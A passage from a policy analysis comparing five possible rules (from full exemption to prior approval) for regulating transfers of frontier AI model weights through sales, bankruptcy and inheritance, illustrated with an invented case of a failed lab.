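2. Lawyers can often turn another kind of deal into one of these without changing who ends up with the weights.
3. Companies that expect to fail a review have the most reason to do this.
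4. The exemption would therefore tend to cover the deals that officials most need to examine.

Some evidence suggests that rules affect the form of deals. ICAEW told the UK government that a business might prefer an asset sale to a share sale if the outcome under the Act seemed more certain. The 23andMe sale also succeeded because of its structure. But neither example shows that the riskiest buyers are the most likely to restructure. ICAEW was describing ordinary businesses that wanted certainty, and 23andMe wanted to avoid a slower and more expensive route.

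The FCC expected few companies to misuse its pro forma exemption. Outsiders could challenge a deal within 30 days of the deal's publication, and the FCC could withdraw its consent if control had actually changed. These safeguards are reasonable for radio, but withdrawing consent wouldn't retrieve copied weights. Even a few abuses could matter, so an AI authority needs a narrower exemption from the start.

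If the exemption covered every sale by a bankruptcy trustee, a lab whose preferred buyer would fail a review could file for bankruptcy and hope the trustee sold the model to that buyer. Lawmakers could avoid this by defining the exemption by the result of a deal instead of its type. For example, they could exempt a reorganisation if the same people kept ultimate control and nobody else received a copy.

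Even that wording would need care. The FCC kept advance review for shareholder fights over board seats because the winners might gain control of a company without buying it, and the same could happen at an AI lab.

Companies could restructure deals to avoid needing approval, which is a good reason not to base an exemption from approval on a deal's legal form. This risk matters less for an exemption from notice, because few companies would restructure a deal to avoid filing a short notice, unless they wanted to keep the deal secret.

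### Five possible rules

| Rule | What the new holder may do at first | Can officials stop the transfer? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Hold and run the model | No | Officials may never learn who has it |
| Notice after the event | Hold and run the model | No | The register is wrong until the notice arrives |
| Notice before the event | Hold and run the model once the notice period ends | Only if another law lets them | Nobody can give notice of an unexpected death |
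| Temporary holding pending approval | Store the weights and keep an existing service running, but not copy, alter or publish them | They can refuse approval, but the new holder already has a copy | Officials have to trust the holder until they decide |
| Prior approval | Nothing until officials approve | Yes | It delays sales and can make an heir an offender |

A reporting regime can use only the first three rules, and the other two require a licensing regime.

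Advance notice of a sale can help even if the notice rule doesn't let officials block it. If officials learn of a sale a month ahead, they can ask the buyer about its security, and many buyers will make improvements to stay on good terms with them. Officials could also stop the sale if another law gives them that power. But if the buyer refuses to cooperate and no other law applies, the sale goes ahead.

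Temporary holding relies on restrictions that are hard to check. Officials can see whether a chatbot is still online, but they may not notice if someone copies the weights. Requiring the new holder to keep them on the old servers under the same security staff would reduce this risk.

Prior approval needs an expiry date, because a buyer's security may get worse between approval and the sale. For wireless licences that need prior approval, the FCC gives the parties 180 days to complete the transfer and report that they have done so. An AI authority might want a shorter period.

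### One failed lab under all five rules

The following invented case has three transfers in 60 days:

- 1 March 2027: An American lab files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy. A trustee takes charge of its weights, which are on rented servers, and the court lets the trustee keep the chatbot online until a sale.
- 15 March: The lab's founder dies. An executor takes charge of the founder's home, including a safe with a backup copy of the weights on a drive.
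- 22 March: A rival agrees to buy the lab's assets if the court approves.
- 5 April: The executor opens the safe and learns what is on the drive.
- 16 April: The court approves the sale.
- 30 April: The sale closes. The rival is due to receive the weights from the trustee and the drive from the executor.

The founder's shares also pass to the executor, but they give no power over the weights because the trustee is running the lab.

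Suppose the law covers anyone who gains possession or control of frontier weights. Notices are due 30 days before or after a transfer, depending on the rule. A new holder who cannot give advance notice has a week to file, and so does anyone with temporary permission. These periods start when the holder learns about the weights. The authority decides on applications within 30 working days.

| Rule | Trustee | Executor | Rival |
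|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | May hold the weights from 1 March and files nothing | May hold the drive and files nothing | May hold and run the model from 30 April and files nothing |
| Notice after the event | May hold the weights; files by 31 March | May hold the drive; files by 5 May | May hold and run the model from 30 April; files by 30 May |
| Notice before the event | May hold the weights; files by 8 March | May hold the drive; files by 12 April | Files by 31 March; may hold and run the model from 30 April |
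| Temporary holding pending approval | May hold the weights and keep the chatbot online; files by 8 March | May store the drive; files by 12 April | Applies on 22 March; may store the weights from 30 April and run the model from 3 May if approved |
| Prior approval | Breaks the law from 1 March; if it applies that day, gets a decision by 12 April | Breaks the law from 15 March | Applies on 22 March; may receive the weights on 3 May if approved |

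The authority learns of each transfer when it receives the filing. If succession were fully exempt, no one would file, and the authority would have to rely on news reports or court records, which are unlikely to mention a copy of the weights stored on a drive in a safe.

If everyone files on the last day allowed under the rule of notice after the event, the authority's record is incomplete throughout the first 90 days. The trustee appears in it only on 31 March, the executor only on 5 May, after the drive has gone to the rival, and the rival only on 30 May. If the rival published the weights on 1 May, officials might learn of it from the press four weeks before the notice was due.

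If the rule requires notice before the event, the authority knows about the trustee by 8 March and about the sale by the end of that month. It has at least 30 days to ask the rival how it will protect the weights. The lab chose when to file for bankruptcy, so a stricter rule could have required it to warn the authority by 30 January. But if the warning had leaked, customers and lenders might have left and made the bankruptcy worse.

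Temporary holding lets the trustee keep the chatbot online for the whole 60 days. If the trustee also has 30 days to apply for full approval and applies on 31 March, the decision isn't due until 12 May, after the trustee has sold the model. The executor can keep the drive in the safe but can't copy it. The rival becomes the owner on schedule but waits three more days to run the model.

Prior approval works reasonably well for the rival, because a three-day delay is unlikely to ruin the sale. But if a different bidder had won an auction on 12 April and applied that day, the decision might not have come until 24 May, more than three weeks after the planned closing.

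The rule works badly for the trustee, who couldn't have applied before the bankruptcy because no one had appointed a trustee. If the trustee switched off the chatbot until the decision on 12 April, many customers would leave. The executor would be breaking the law for three weeks before learning what was on the drive. A statute could solve both problems by giving trustees and executors temporary permission while still requiring buyers to get prior approval.

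Suppose the authority refuses the transfer on 3 May because the rival's security is too weak. Under prior approval, the trustee still has the weights and can look for another buyer. Under temporary holding, unless the statute required the trustee to keep the weights until the decision, the rival has had a copy for three days, and officials have to trust it to delete that copy.
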